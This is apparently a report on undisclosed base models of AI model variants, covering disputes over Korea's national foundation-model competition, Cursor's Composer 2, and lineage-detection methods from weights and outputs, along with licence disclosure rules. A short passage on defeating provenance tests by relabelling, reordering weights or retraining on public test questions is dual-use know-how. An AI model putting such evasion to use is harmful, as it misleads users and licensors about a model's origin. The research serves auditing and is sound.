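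Naver Cloud was one of five teams that presented their models in December 2025. Its models included HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, a reasoning model extended to handle images and sound. The model's image encoder, which converts pictures into numbers for the language model, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver responded that it had developed the core of its models itself. It also said that it had its own encoder and had made very little use of Qwen's, but Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ministry disregarded this explanation because Naver gave it after the evaluation had begun.

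On 15 January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver, whose score was high enough to advance. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports the ministry's reasoning. The technical requirements allowed teams to use open-source tools but made them train the model from newly initialised weights. The policy requirements were that no outside licence could restrict the country's control of the model, and that teams be open about what they had used and comply with open-source licences. Naver's encoder came without licensing restrictions, so the problem was its inherited weights. Naver accepted the decision and didn't try to rejoin.

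Reports differ on whether Naver used the encoder unchanged or in a fine-tuned version. The difference did not matter under the ministry's rule, because both versions would have started from Qwen's weights. The model combined Naver's own language model with one component from elsewhere, and none of Hugging Face's four base-model relations describes that combination. A publisher in this position would have to explain it in the text of the model card.

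Upstage, another of the five teams, withstood a more serious accusation. On 1 January Ko Seok-hyun, the head of a rival start-up, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko had compared the models' layer-normalisation weights, a small set of numbers that rescale the data inside each layer, and found a similarity of 96.8% in places. Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed the model's complete training record. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute ended with a public apology and technical verification.

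Upstage had borrowed open-source code for running its model, and Digital Today reports that it corrected the wording of its licence credit. SK Telecom also faced questions about its A.X K1, which partly resembled a DeepSeek model. According to Digital Today, the company said the similarity was in the code that runs the model and was unrelated to how the model was trained.

| Team | What it took from elsewhere | Inherited weights | First-round result |
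|---|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | Image encoder from Qwen | Yes | Disqualified |
| Upstage | Code for running the model | No | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | Code for running the model | No, according to the company | Advanced |

The evaluators criticised both Upstage and SK Telecom for not crediting open-source work properly and lowered their scores, but didn't disqualify either company for it. That seems right, because copied code is easy to replace, unlike inherited weights, which were shaped by another developer's training data.

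The ministry then made originality a more explicit part of the competition. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that outside experts checked every second-round model against a minimum standard of originality, and that the points for originality and usefulness rose from 10 to 15. Upstage reached the third round in August. Its new licence requires anyone who distributes a variant of Solar Open 2 to disclose its origin by starting the variant's name with "Solar" and displaying "Built with Solar" (서, 2026, *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*).

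### Why publishers leave the base out

Cursor called its omission a mistake but did not explain how it happened. It may have been only a mistake, and outsiders have had to guess at other motives. In the 2026 survey of publishers and users, a minority of publishers admitted to secrecy.

A company can have an honest commercial reason for not disclosing its base model. Choosing a base takes work, and a competitor who learns that Cursor preferred Kimi K2.5 to GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 can skip some of it. But keeping this secret can't have been very valuable to Cursor, because the company published both its choice and its selection tests soon afterwards.

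Reputation probably mattered more. VentureBeat points out that investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion on the understanding that it was an AI research company, and a launch post that opened by naming another company's model would have weakened that impression. The motive is understandable, but investors and customers would want to know about the base model for the same reason.

Political sensitivity is a stronger reason for not naming the base. An American company that names a Chinese base may face procurement restrictions and lose customers who would have been satisfied with the product. It could reasonably consider this unfair when the model runs on American servers and Moonshot never sees the customers' code. But customers need to know the base to follow any rule they have against Chinese models, or to decide whether to test for political bias or hidden weaknesses.

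Some companies have named a Chinese base at launch and accepted the risk. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, named Kimi K3 as the base of its Tenet model, and the information company Thomson Reuters disclosed that it had built on Qwen. Lawyers are cautious customers, so these companies' willingness to disclose suggests that the commercial risk may be smaller than others fear. HUMAIN took less of a risk, since working with a Chinese company is less controversial in Saudi Arabia. The publicity was welcome for MiniMax. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) reports that MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 11.3% on the morning of 4 September, though they closed only 1.8% higher.

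The best argument for not disclosing a base model is that enough further training produces a different model. Cursor used about three times as much compute to train Composer 2 as went into its base, Kimi K2.5, and a customer who judged Composer 2 by Kimi K2.5's benchmark scores would be misled.

Compute is a poor measure of what a variant has inherited. If three quarters of the compute came after the base model, it doesn't follow that three quarters of the model's knowledge or flaws did. The later training started from Kimi K2.5's weights, which reflected data that Cursor hadn't chosen, and Moonshot's licence covers derivatives however much work has gone into them. A large share of later compute is a good reason to describe the later training in detail alongside the base. Robinson did this after the discovery, in a couple of sentences that would have fitted in the launch post.

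### How the omissions came to light

Fynn identified the base of Composer 2 from a label that Cursor's staff had written, and the researchers on X identified the base of HUMAIN M3 by recognising a pair of published numbers. Neither identification required analysing any weights. Rakuten's users found their clue in a text file that the company had to include so that standard software could load the model. These clues were still there because nobody had tried very hard to remove them.

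A publisher who tried to hide the base model could defeat most of these checks. Changing a label on a server is trivial. Changing the architecture name in a configuration file is harder, because the publisher also has to supply code that recognises the new name, but 01.AI had done that without intending to deceive anyone. Customers of a hosted model may never see either. Fynn's method worked on Composer 2 only because Cursor had not protected that model's traffic, and it would have failed on Composer 1.5, whose traffic Cursor had protected.

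These were also prominent releases. Thousands of developers use Cursor and have the skills to inspect it, and rival companies had an interest in examining the Korean entries. A fine-tune by an unknown publisher with 300 downloads gets no such attention, and neither does a model inside a company's customer-service software. The known cases therefore can't be used to estimate how many base models remain hidden. A count of them would mostly reflect how closely people looked, and it would include some mistakes. For example, Ko's 96.8% figure looked for a day like stronger evidence against Upstage than the line in a configuration file did against Rakuten.

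## Identifying a base model without disclosure: tests on weights and outputs

The people who identified the base models of Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0 relied on labels that the companies could have removed. The traces that a base model leaves in a variant's weights are harder to remove. If those weights are public and the parent is on a list of candidates, a short computation usually identifies the parent. Outputs alone often show which family a model belongs to, but they don't reliably identify its exact parent. Neither kind of test reveals much about how the developer modified the base model.

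### Distances between weights

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Two models trained from scratch start from different random numbers, so weights in the same position are unrelated, even if the matrices have the same shapes. Cosine similarity shows this difference: it is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a 4-bit copy of it, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

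Distances can also show how relatives are connected. Suppose two people fine-tune a model P. The first moves its weights by 3 units and gets A, and the second moves them by 4 units in a perpendicular direction and gets B. By Pythagoras' theorem, A and B are 5 units apart, so each is closer to its parent than to its sibling. A third person then fine-tunes A into C, moving 2 units in yet another perpendicular direction. These are all the distances:

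| | P | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |
| A | 3 | – | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | – | 5.4 |
| C | 3.6 | 2 | 5.4 | – |

The shortest set of links that joins all four models is A–C, P–A and P–B, which is the true family tree.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* introduced this way of building trees in 2024. In a test tree of 21 image models, the distance between two models' weights had a 0.99 correlation with the number of steps between them. The method first sorts models into unrelated families by distance and then builds a tree for each. The method also works on language models. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to form 25 small trees, and weight distances recovered every link.

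Models modified with adapters need a different measure of distance. When a publisher merges a rank-8 adapter into its base model, the two models' matrices differ by a matrix of rank 8 at most, however large the individual changes are. Two models made from the same base with adapters of ranks 8 and 16 can differ by a matrix of rank 24. Using rank as the distance, the 2024 researchers identified every link correctly in five trees whose adapters had varying ranks, compared with 78% of links using ordinary distance.

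A user who knows the base model can also subtract its weights from the variant's and compute the rank of the difference, which can reveal that the change came from an adapter and roughly how large the adapter was.

### Which model came first

The distances in the table fit a second history equally well. C could be the original, with A made from C, P from A, and B from P. To choose between the two histories, a researcher needs a property that changes in a known direction during training.

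The 2024 paper uses extreme weights. For the weights w in a matrix, with mean μ, it computes the kurtosis:

k = average of (w − μ)⁴ / [average of (w − μ)²]²

This number is large when a few weights lie very far from the rest. The researchers found that it rises while a model learns from broad data and falls during narrower fine-tuning, so the original model in a family of fine-tunes should have the highest value. Their program adds a penalty to every link from a model with a lower value to one with a higher value, then finds the tree with the lowest total score in which each model except the root has exactly one parent.

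In five trees of fully fine-tuned image models, the program identified 85% to 100% of the links correctly. It also recovered three of the four links among five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but wrongly placed version 1.4 under version 1.3, its sibling. The researchers had to specify whether each model came from broad or narrow training. For Stable Diffusion they reversed the rule, because each version had continued the broad training.

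The kurtosis rule works less well on language models. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested it on 176 language models in 16 families in *Witness Overlap*, taking publishers' declared lineages as correct. The rule correctly identified which model was the parent in 74.4% of parent–child pairs, and the full 2024 method identified the original model in only three families.

Li and colleagues proposed comparing angles instead. From P, the directions to A and B are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. From A, the directions to P and B both lead partly back towards P, and their cosine is 3/5 (0.6). From B, the cosine is 4/5 (0.8). To decide whether P or A came first, the method compares the cosines at P and A, using B as a "witness", and picks the model with the lower value as the parent.

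Real models behave much like the example. The cosine averaged 0.023 at parents and 0.553 at children. The method got 95.3% of directions right with a single witness and 99.4% when it averaged over every available witness. After Li and colleagues quantised (rounded) three whole families to 8 bits, it still got all 37 directions right when it used every witness.

The method can fail when the child has changed much less than the witness. Let λ be the child's distance from the parent divided by the witness's distance, and ρ the cosine at the parent. The rule gives the right answer only if

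ρ < λ/2

Suppose the child moved 1 unit and the witness 4, and the cosine between their directions is 0.2. Then λ/2 is 0.125, which is less than 0.2, so the condition fails. The cosine at the child is about 0.05, lower than the parent's 0.2, so the method misidentifies the child as the parent. All 73 errors among 1,542 single-witness comparisons occurred where this condition failed, and 34 of them were in the family of SmolLM2-135M, a very small model.

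The method also has to distinguish parent models from siblings, which is harder. Its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of pair, was 82.4%. If a rival of the invented company Northgate had also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a test like this could wrongly suggest that one firm had copied the other.

### Checking one model against a list

Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool, modelDNA, for people who have a single suspicious model rather than a whole family to analyse. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes. It can read so little because it samples the same positions in every model of a given shape, and half a million sampled weights are enough to estimate the cosine for an entire group of matrices. It compares the sample with stored samples from its reference collection and adds three other kinds of evidence, such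 as how widely the weights spread in each layer. It then gives a probability for each candidate.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose developers had documented the parent somewhere other than the metadata field. It ranked the right parent first among eight candidates for all 13 models they scored. The highest probability for any of the 107 wrong pairings they also scored was 0.66, and the lowest for a right one was 0.94, so the reporting threshold of 0.90 separated the two groups. The result is good, but the test was small. A tool that was right only 80% of the time would still get all 13 right in about one of every 18 such tests.

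The tool can also estimate the proportions in which parent models were merged. Each sampled weight gives one equation for the proportions. Many sets of proportions could satisfy one equation, but few fit hundreds of thousands of them. The tool fits the proportions to the differences from the base and requires them to add up to 1. Without that requirement, the fit would be unstable because the parents are nearly identical to the base and to each other.

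Monarch-7B is a merge of three models with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated these as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from the samples alone, each within 0.011 of the published figure. It still labelled the case "ambiguous", because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had randomly dropped some of the changes. The threshold for calling something a merge is strict because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little.

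The tool is less reliable at identifying how a model was modified. It classified a lightly fine-tuned Llama 2 as a quantised copy because the fine-tuning had changed the weights so little. It makes the opposite mistake with models quantised to 4 bits or fewer, because rounding can change the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. In both cases, it still identifies the right parent model.

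### Comparing outputs

Customers of a hosted model such as Composer 2 can't compare its weights with those of other models. They can instead give it and a suspected parent the same sentence openings and count how often both continue with the same token. The count means little by itself, since any competent model will complete "The capital of France is" in the same way, so the tester also needs control models known to be unrelated.

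Suppose that, over 1,000 prompts, the suspect matches the candidate parent 620 times and no control matches the parent more than 450 times. Such counts typically vary by about 15 by chance, so a gap of at least 170 is far too large to be luck. The gap is evidence that the suspect is closer to the candidate than the controls are, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the controls were chosen.

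Li and colleagues ran a 2025 test of this kind, developed by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, on their 176 language models. It detected 146 of 160 true relationships and produced one false positive in 2,400 comparisons. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ran the same test using each model's recommended input format, so many pretrained parents received plain text while their chat-tuned descendants received text in a chat template. For pretrained parents, the test did no better than guessing. When Zhang and colleagues sent plain text to every model, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 98.8% of the time. Testers can't always do this, because the company that hosts a model controls its template.

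Stemma looks for shared mistakes, because unrelated models often agree on right answers. It selects 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent model confidently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does. It also changes the order of the options, in case a model tends to pick a particular letter. In one example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent to 39 of the 40 questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so for only 10. With randomly chosen questions, the counts were 32 and 21.

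Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. But Zhang and colleagues counted any two members of a family as related, including siblings, and the score doesn't show which model was derived from the other. A positive result for Tenancy-8B and Qwen3-8B would not show whether Northgate started from Qwen3-8B itself or from somebody else's fine-tune of it.

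Ogawa and colleagues tried to find the exact parent without access to weights. Their method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to given text, which some hosts provide. Fine-tuning on a task makes that task's examples more probable, and later descendants partly keep the increase. Here are invented changes in average log-probability, measured from each candidate to a model that somebody made by fine-tuning its parent on translation:

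| Candidate | Translation | Maths | Summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grandparent | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sibling trained on summaries | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The score is the largest increase minus the greater of the second-largest increase and the size of the largest decrease. Only the true parent should differ from the child by a single task.

With the actual training examples, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time. With similar examples that the models hadn't been trained on, this fell to 56%, only slightly better than the 51% from a simple comparison of outputs. Ogawa and colleagues also assumed that the tester knew the original model and all the fine-tuning tasks, and that no intermediate model was missing, so the tester would already have most of the information in a disclosure.

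### The order of the training data

Agreement between two models' outputs does not reliably show that one descends from the other. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that independently trained models with similar training data can resemble each other more than descendants resemble their parent. Their test avoids this problem by using the order of the training data.

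Developers normally shuffle their data at random, and a model remembers the passages it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early. (A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped and written on again, leaving traces of the older text.) The test has four steps:

1. Take a sample of passages from the parent's training data and note when the parent saw each one.
2. Compute how probable each passage is according to the suspect model.
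3. Adjust for how predictable the passage is in general, using a model known to be unrelated.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the adjusted probabilities and the training order.

A model trained independently could have seen the same passages, but it would have no connection to this particular shuffle. Any correlation with it would be a coincidence, and a tester can calculate exactly how unlikely that coincidence is.

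The real correlations are only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With a million passages, chance correlations are typically around 0.001, and a correlation of 0.01 is ten times that. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most one in a hundred million.

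The test also found what is probably a labelling error. EleutherAI's documentation says pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the deduplicated copy of the Pile, but the model's outputs correlate with the order of the text in the standard version. The probability of this happening by chance is about 10⁻⁶⁰. The test can't distinguish between training on the wrong dataset and uploading the wrong file. Researchers use the Pythia models to study training, and any who compared this model with the standard 2.8-billion-parameter model to measure the effect of deduplication were probably comparing two models trained on the same text.

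Outsiders can't use this test on most undisclosed variants, though, because few developers publish their training data, let alone its order. A developer that suspects someone has used its model can run the test privately. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result.

### Several candidates and several ancestors

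Most of these tests compare one pair of models at a time, so the risk of a false match grows with the number of candidates. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, testing 50 unrelated candidates produces at least one false match 39% of the time. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that older methods made more false matches as the list of candidates grew.

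Their alternative examines all the candidates together and returns a set of likely ancestors. It measures how far each candidate's outputs are from the suspect's, then repeatedly shuffles these distances among the candidates to test whether the closest one is closer than chance would explain if all were equally distant. If it is, the method moves that candidate into the set and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when the closest remaining candidate is no closer than chance would explain.

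The user sets an error rate. If it is 5%, for example, the set should include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time, given enough prompts. In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

This guarantee covers missed ancestors, but users could easily mistake it for a guarantee against false accusations. An unrelated model trained on similar data may be closer to the suspect than the other candidates are, and the method would then include it in the set. Qiu and colleagues' proof that the set is exactly right assumes that every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated model, but Kuditipudi and colleagues' comparison shows that this isn't always true. The set is still a sensible shortlist for someone who plans to examine the weights or ask the publisher.

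### Predicting missing metadata

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* fills in missing metadata but doesn't test whether one model descends from another. The researchers trained a classifier on the names of the entries in models' configuration files and the tags on their Hugging Face pages. Some clues are almost conclusive. For example, when a variant gains the tag "gptq", its configuration file nearly always gains an entry for the number of bits.

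The classifier predicted the modification method correctly for 91.4% of models. Its average accuracy was only 66.7% when every method counted equally, so it did much worse on rarer methods. It predicted 78.6% of licences correctly. That may be good enough to estimate how common each licence is on Hugging Face, but someone who wants to use a particular model still needs the publisher's permission.

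The researchers then applied the classifier to 167,089 models with missing entries. The number of lineage chains with a known or predicted method roughly quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The abstract reports an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the new chains' share of the final total. Fine-tuning became the most common pattern, which suggests that publishers often leave it unstated. All these chains depend on parent models that publishers or their software had named, so the classifier can't help when the base model is the missing entry.

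It also gives an answer for every model, however weak the evidence. It was trained on models whose publishers had filled in the fields, and publishers who leave them empty may make different kinds of models. A predicted entry could be a useful suggestion for a publisher to confirm during an upload. If a site displayed it as ordinary metadata, readers would think the publisher had disclosed it.

### When the error rates don't apply

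The published error rates come mostly from models whose publishers disclosed their origins, because researchers cannot score a test without knowing the right answer. Li and colleagues took their correct answers from declared lineages, and Qiu and colleagues excluded models without an explicit parent. But a publisher who names the parent has no reason to disguise it, so these rates may not hold for models whose publishers hide it. The models tested were also fairly small. The largest had 3 billion weights in Qiu and colleagues' benchmark and 14 billion in Zhang and colleagues', compared with 671 billion for Rakuten AI 3.0.

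Comparing weights can identify a base model only if that model is among the candidates. Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B. When the candidates included Monarch-7B, the tool assigned it 100% of the weighting. When they included only older ancestors, it assigned 44% to a grandparent. That figure reflects shared ancestry, but a reader could easily mistake it for the grandparent's share in a merge. If Northgate had fine-tuned a private model that it never published, no weight comparison could identify that model.

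Traces of a base model can survive a great deal of further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues still detected the original data order in an OLMo model after it was trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, though they needed 256 million tokens of queries. Three small Pythia fine-tunes largely escaped detection, but they had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Changing a model's structure is an easier way to escape some tests. SOLAR-10.7B's developers expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA reported no match because it compares models layer by layer.

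A publisher can disguise a model's origin by reordering its weights. The order of a network's internal units doesn't affect its output, but if someone reorders the rows of one matrix and the matching columns of the next, comparing weights position by position will show little in common with the base model. modelDNA therefore also compares singular values, which reordering doesn't change. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that published attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. Reordering doesn't help against output tests, but Zhang and colleagues took their questions from a public exam, so a publisher could train a model to answer them differently.

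A similarity score is hard to interpret without scores for unrelated models, and misreading it can lead to a false accusation. To judge the 96.8% similarity that someone cited against Upstage, readers needed to know how similar the same weights are in unrelated models. modelDNA therefore prints such comparison figures next to every score.

People can also misuse a true similarity. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a publisher who takes credit for somebody else's model by presenting a close relative of that model, such as a copy of its grandparent, as its parent. The weights would be similar, so a test that detects only relatedness would support the false claim. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their score as the sole basis for attributing a model or taking action against its publisher.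 That is good advice for all these tests, especially when the accused publisher can settle the matter by opening its training records, as Upstage did.

### What nobody can recover

Suppose Northgate had published Tenancy-8B's weights with an empty model card. This is what an outsider could hope to learn:

| Missing information | From the weights | From outputs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Usually, if it is among the candidates | Usually the family, less often the exact parent |
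| Method | An adapter and its rank, or the proportions of a merge, if the base or parents are available | No |
| Training data | No | Only a check of data the tester already has |
| Learning rate, number of passes, software | No | No |
| Intended use | No | A guess from what the model does well |
| Tests the publisher ran | No | No |

The most serious loss is information about the training data. Subtracting Qwen3-8B's weights from Tenancy-8B's gives billions of small changes, and none of these methods can recover the questions about tenancy law from them. An outsider couldn't find out whether the answers came from lawyers or from another company's model, or whether they included clients' private letters. The order-of-data test and Ogawa and colleagues' method can show that a model was probably trained on certain text, but only to someone who already has that text or something very similar.

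An outsider can't recover the publisher's evaluations from the weights. They can test the model again, but that won't show that Northgate tried it on Scottish tenancies, got poor results and decided to offer it only in England.

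## What licences and regulators require a modifier to disclose

The common licences for open models require a modifier to pass on certain notices, and some also require the name of the base model's family. None of the licences described here requires the modifier to disclose the method or the recipe. The EU's AI Act can require disclosure of both, but generally only if the modification used more than a third as much computing power as the base model's training, and hardly any variants come close to that.

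### What the licences require

Apache 2.0 is the most common licence among popular open models, used by 223 of the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face (Chae, Kim and colleagues, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (Apache Software Foundation, 2004) requires anyone who distributes a modified work to include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and pass on the original's NOTICE file if it has one. Modified files must also carry "prominent notices stating that You changed the files".

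The invented company Northgate, which fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to make Tenancy-8B, could meet that last condition with the words "Northgate changed this file". It wouldn't have to mention fine-tuning or tenancy law, and it would have to name Qwen only if the notices it passed on did.

The foundation wrote the licence for software, and some of its definitions fit models awkwardly. It distinguishes "source" form, which people prefer for making modifications, from "object" form, which is produced by mechanical transformation. A 4-bit file like the invented volunteer pennyweight's looks more like object form. The duty to keep old copyright notices applies only to source form, so pennyweight may have less to pass on than Northgate did, but must still include the licence text and the change notice. The licence's definition of derivative works excludes anything that remains separable from the original.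 An adapter file contains none of the base model's weights, so its publisher can at least argue that the conditions don't apply.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires more. Anyone who distributes a variant must supply the licence and a notice file with Meta's copyright line, and display "Built with Llama" prominently on a website, in the product or in its documentation. The variant's name must also begin with "Llama". If Northgate had started from a Llama model, it would have had to call the result something like Llama-Tenancy-8B. The Llama 3.2 licence has the same naming rule.

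A name is a good place for this information because people see it even if they never open the model card. But "Llama" doesn't identify the exact model or version, and Meta's notice gives only the generation. If Northgate had started from someone else's fine-tune of Llama, it could also have followed the rule without mentioning that fine-tune.

The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, even if they contain none of its weights. Meta says in its FAQ that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restricted such training, and that it has allowed it with attribution since Llama 3.1. A reader who sees "Llama" at the start of a name therefore can't tell whether Llama was the base model or a source of training data. The rule can also conflict with Upstage's licence for Solar Open 2, which requires the names of variants to start with "Solar". Someone who fine-tuned that model on text from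 Llama 4 couldn't choose a name that met both requirements.

The rules for a Gemma variant depend on which generation it was built from. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, apply to the generations before Gemma 4. They require the publisher of a variant to include the terms, mark modified files as modified, add a short notice that mentions Gemma, and bind its own users to Google's list of prohibited uses. The same duties apply to any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma. For the newest generation, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a switch to Apache 2.0, which has no list of prohibited uses. Readers can therefore no longer tell which rules apply to a variant described only as "fine-tuned from Gemma".

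The licences also differ for models that a company runs on its own servers. Apache's conditions apply to distributing copies, and a customer who sends requests to a server never receives a copy. If Cursor had built Composer 2 on an Apache-licensed model, it would probably not have had to give its customers any notice. Google's older terms treat hosting as distribution, and Meta's display rule covers services that contain a Llama model.

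| Licence | Base model | Method | Recipe | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Only if the old copyright notice reveals it | No | No | Anyone who gets a copy |
| Apache 2.0 | Only if the old notices reveal it | Only that files changed | No | Anyone who gets a copy |
| Gemma terms, before Gemma 4 | "Gemma", in a notice | Only that files changed | No | Anyone who gets a copy; users of a hosted model get the terms |
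| Llama 4 | "Llama", in the name and a notice | No | No | Anyone who gets a copy, and the public through the display |

### When a variant has a different licence from its parent

Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models on Hugging Face. In 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000, the child had a different licence from its parent. Many of these changes loosened the terms. For example, when the child of a Gemma model changed licence, it most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Laufer and colleagues also arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes ran from an earlier licence to a later one. Seven of the first eight licences in that order were Gemma, Llama or other restrictive licences. The researchers suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement.

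Whether a new label breaches the parent's terms depends on what those terms allow:

| Parent's licence | Variant's licence | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | MIT | Allowed, if the publisher still passes on the Apache licence and notices |
| Apache 2.0 | Non-commercial | Allowed on the same condition |
| Gemma terms | Apache 2.0 | Probably a breach, because Apache 2.0 lacks Google's use restrictions |
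| Llama 3.1 | Apache 2.0 | Probably a breach, unless the publisher also passes on Meta's terms |
| Non-commercial | MIT | The publisher is offering rights that it doesn't have |
| Any, with the same owner | Any | Allowed, because owners can choose new terms for their own work |

The first two rows follow from a sentence in the Apache licence that lets a modifier offer a derivative work "as a whole" under different terms, provided the modifier meets the licence's other conditions. The Gemma terms also let a modifier add terms, but only ones that don't conflict with Google's.

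FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an example of the fourth row. Its model card lists Apache 2.0, although the model derives from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), which uses the model in its experiments, treats it as subject to Meta's licence as well. Users can take this cautious approach only if the publisher has disclosed the base model. DeepSeek handles the same situation better. According to Chae and colleagues, its distilled models come under both the MIT licence and the terms of the models they started from.

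The 15% figure is therefore not a breach rate. Some publishers own both models, and others may have private permission, as Cursor did for Kimi K2.5. The other 85% don't necessarily comply, since a variant can have the right label but none of the required notices. The comparison also excludes publishers who never declared a parent.

Studies that count licence conflicts directly have a similar problem. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* reports that 34.8% of "license lineage patterns" were incompatible, most often because a non-commercial licence was followed by one that allows commercial use. A pattern is a sequence of licences down a family tree, such as Gemma followed by MIT. The researchers found 250 different patterns in 60,965 chains of models. The percentage apparently counts each pattern once, however many chains it occurred in,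 since 34.8% of 250 is exactly 87. The share of chains with a conflict could therefore be far lower. After the researchers filled in missing licences with predictions, the share of incompatible patterns rose to 36.8%, which matches 154 of 419.

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) counts licence conflicts between models and their base models. Pairs of Apache 2.0 and MIT, in either direction, account for 22% of them. A modifier can satisfy both licences by keeping both sets of notices, so these conflicts are only a matter of missing notices. Pairs of Apache 2.0 and the Llama 2 licence, where a modifier may have dropped real restrictions, account for only 4%.

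### Whether publishers comply

Model repositories with permissive licences usually lack the full licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* checked 4,077 models labelled with Apache 2.0, MIT or BSD-3-Clause, which allow almost any use as long as people keep the notices. Only 4.2% of the repositories contained the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Large organisations did no better, as only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organisations had both.

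The audit calls the rest non-compliant, which is too strong for original models. A developer doesn't need a licence to distribute its own work, so leaving out the licence text doesn't breach any condition. But a modifier can't pass on a copyright notice that the original developer never supplied. Google's BERT, for example, includes the licence text but doesn't identify a copyright holder. The audit also didn't check for Apache's change notice, the only condition that concerns modification.

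There is more evidence about applications than about variants. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the licences of models with those of the software projects that use them. In 35.5% of cases, the project replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. The researchers also built a program that suggests compatible licences. It found at least one for 86.4% of the conflicts, which suggests that most of the developers could have complied by choosing a different licence.

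*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Applications kept licences written specifically for AI, such as Llama's, in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that prohibits certain uses. Of the 321 applications built on it that declared a licence, 314 dropped StarCoder's.

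Some of these developers may have done nothing wrong. The researchers found the applications by searching for code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name. Such a program may contain none of the weights, since each user downloads them separately, and its author can reasonably license the code under different terms. But a user who reads only the application's licence won't learn that the model has restrictions. Publishers of variants have a weaker excuse, because they usually distribute the modified weights themselves.

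### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

Apache 2.0 and MIT are copyright licences, and courts haven't settled whether model weights qualify for copyright. Chae and colleagues consider weights less likely to qualify than source code, because copyright requires a human author. If nobody holds copyright in a set of weights, a modifier who ignores the notice conditions may not have infringed copyright. It is also unclear what counts as a derivative work, though a fine-tune is an easier case than a model trained on another model's outputs.

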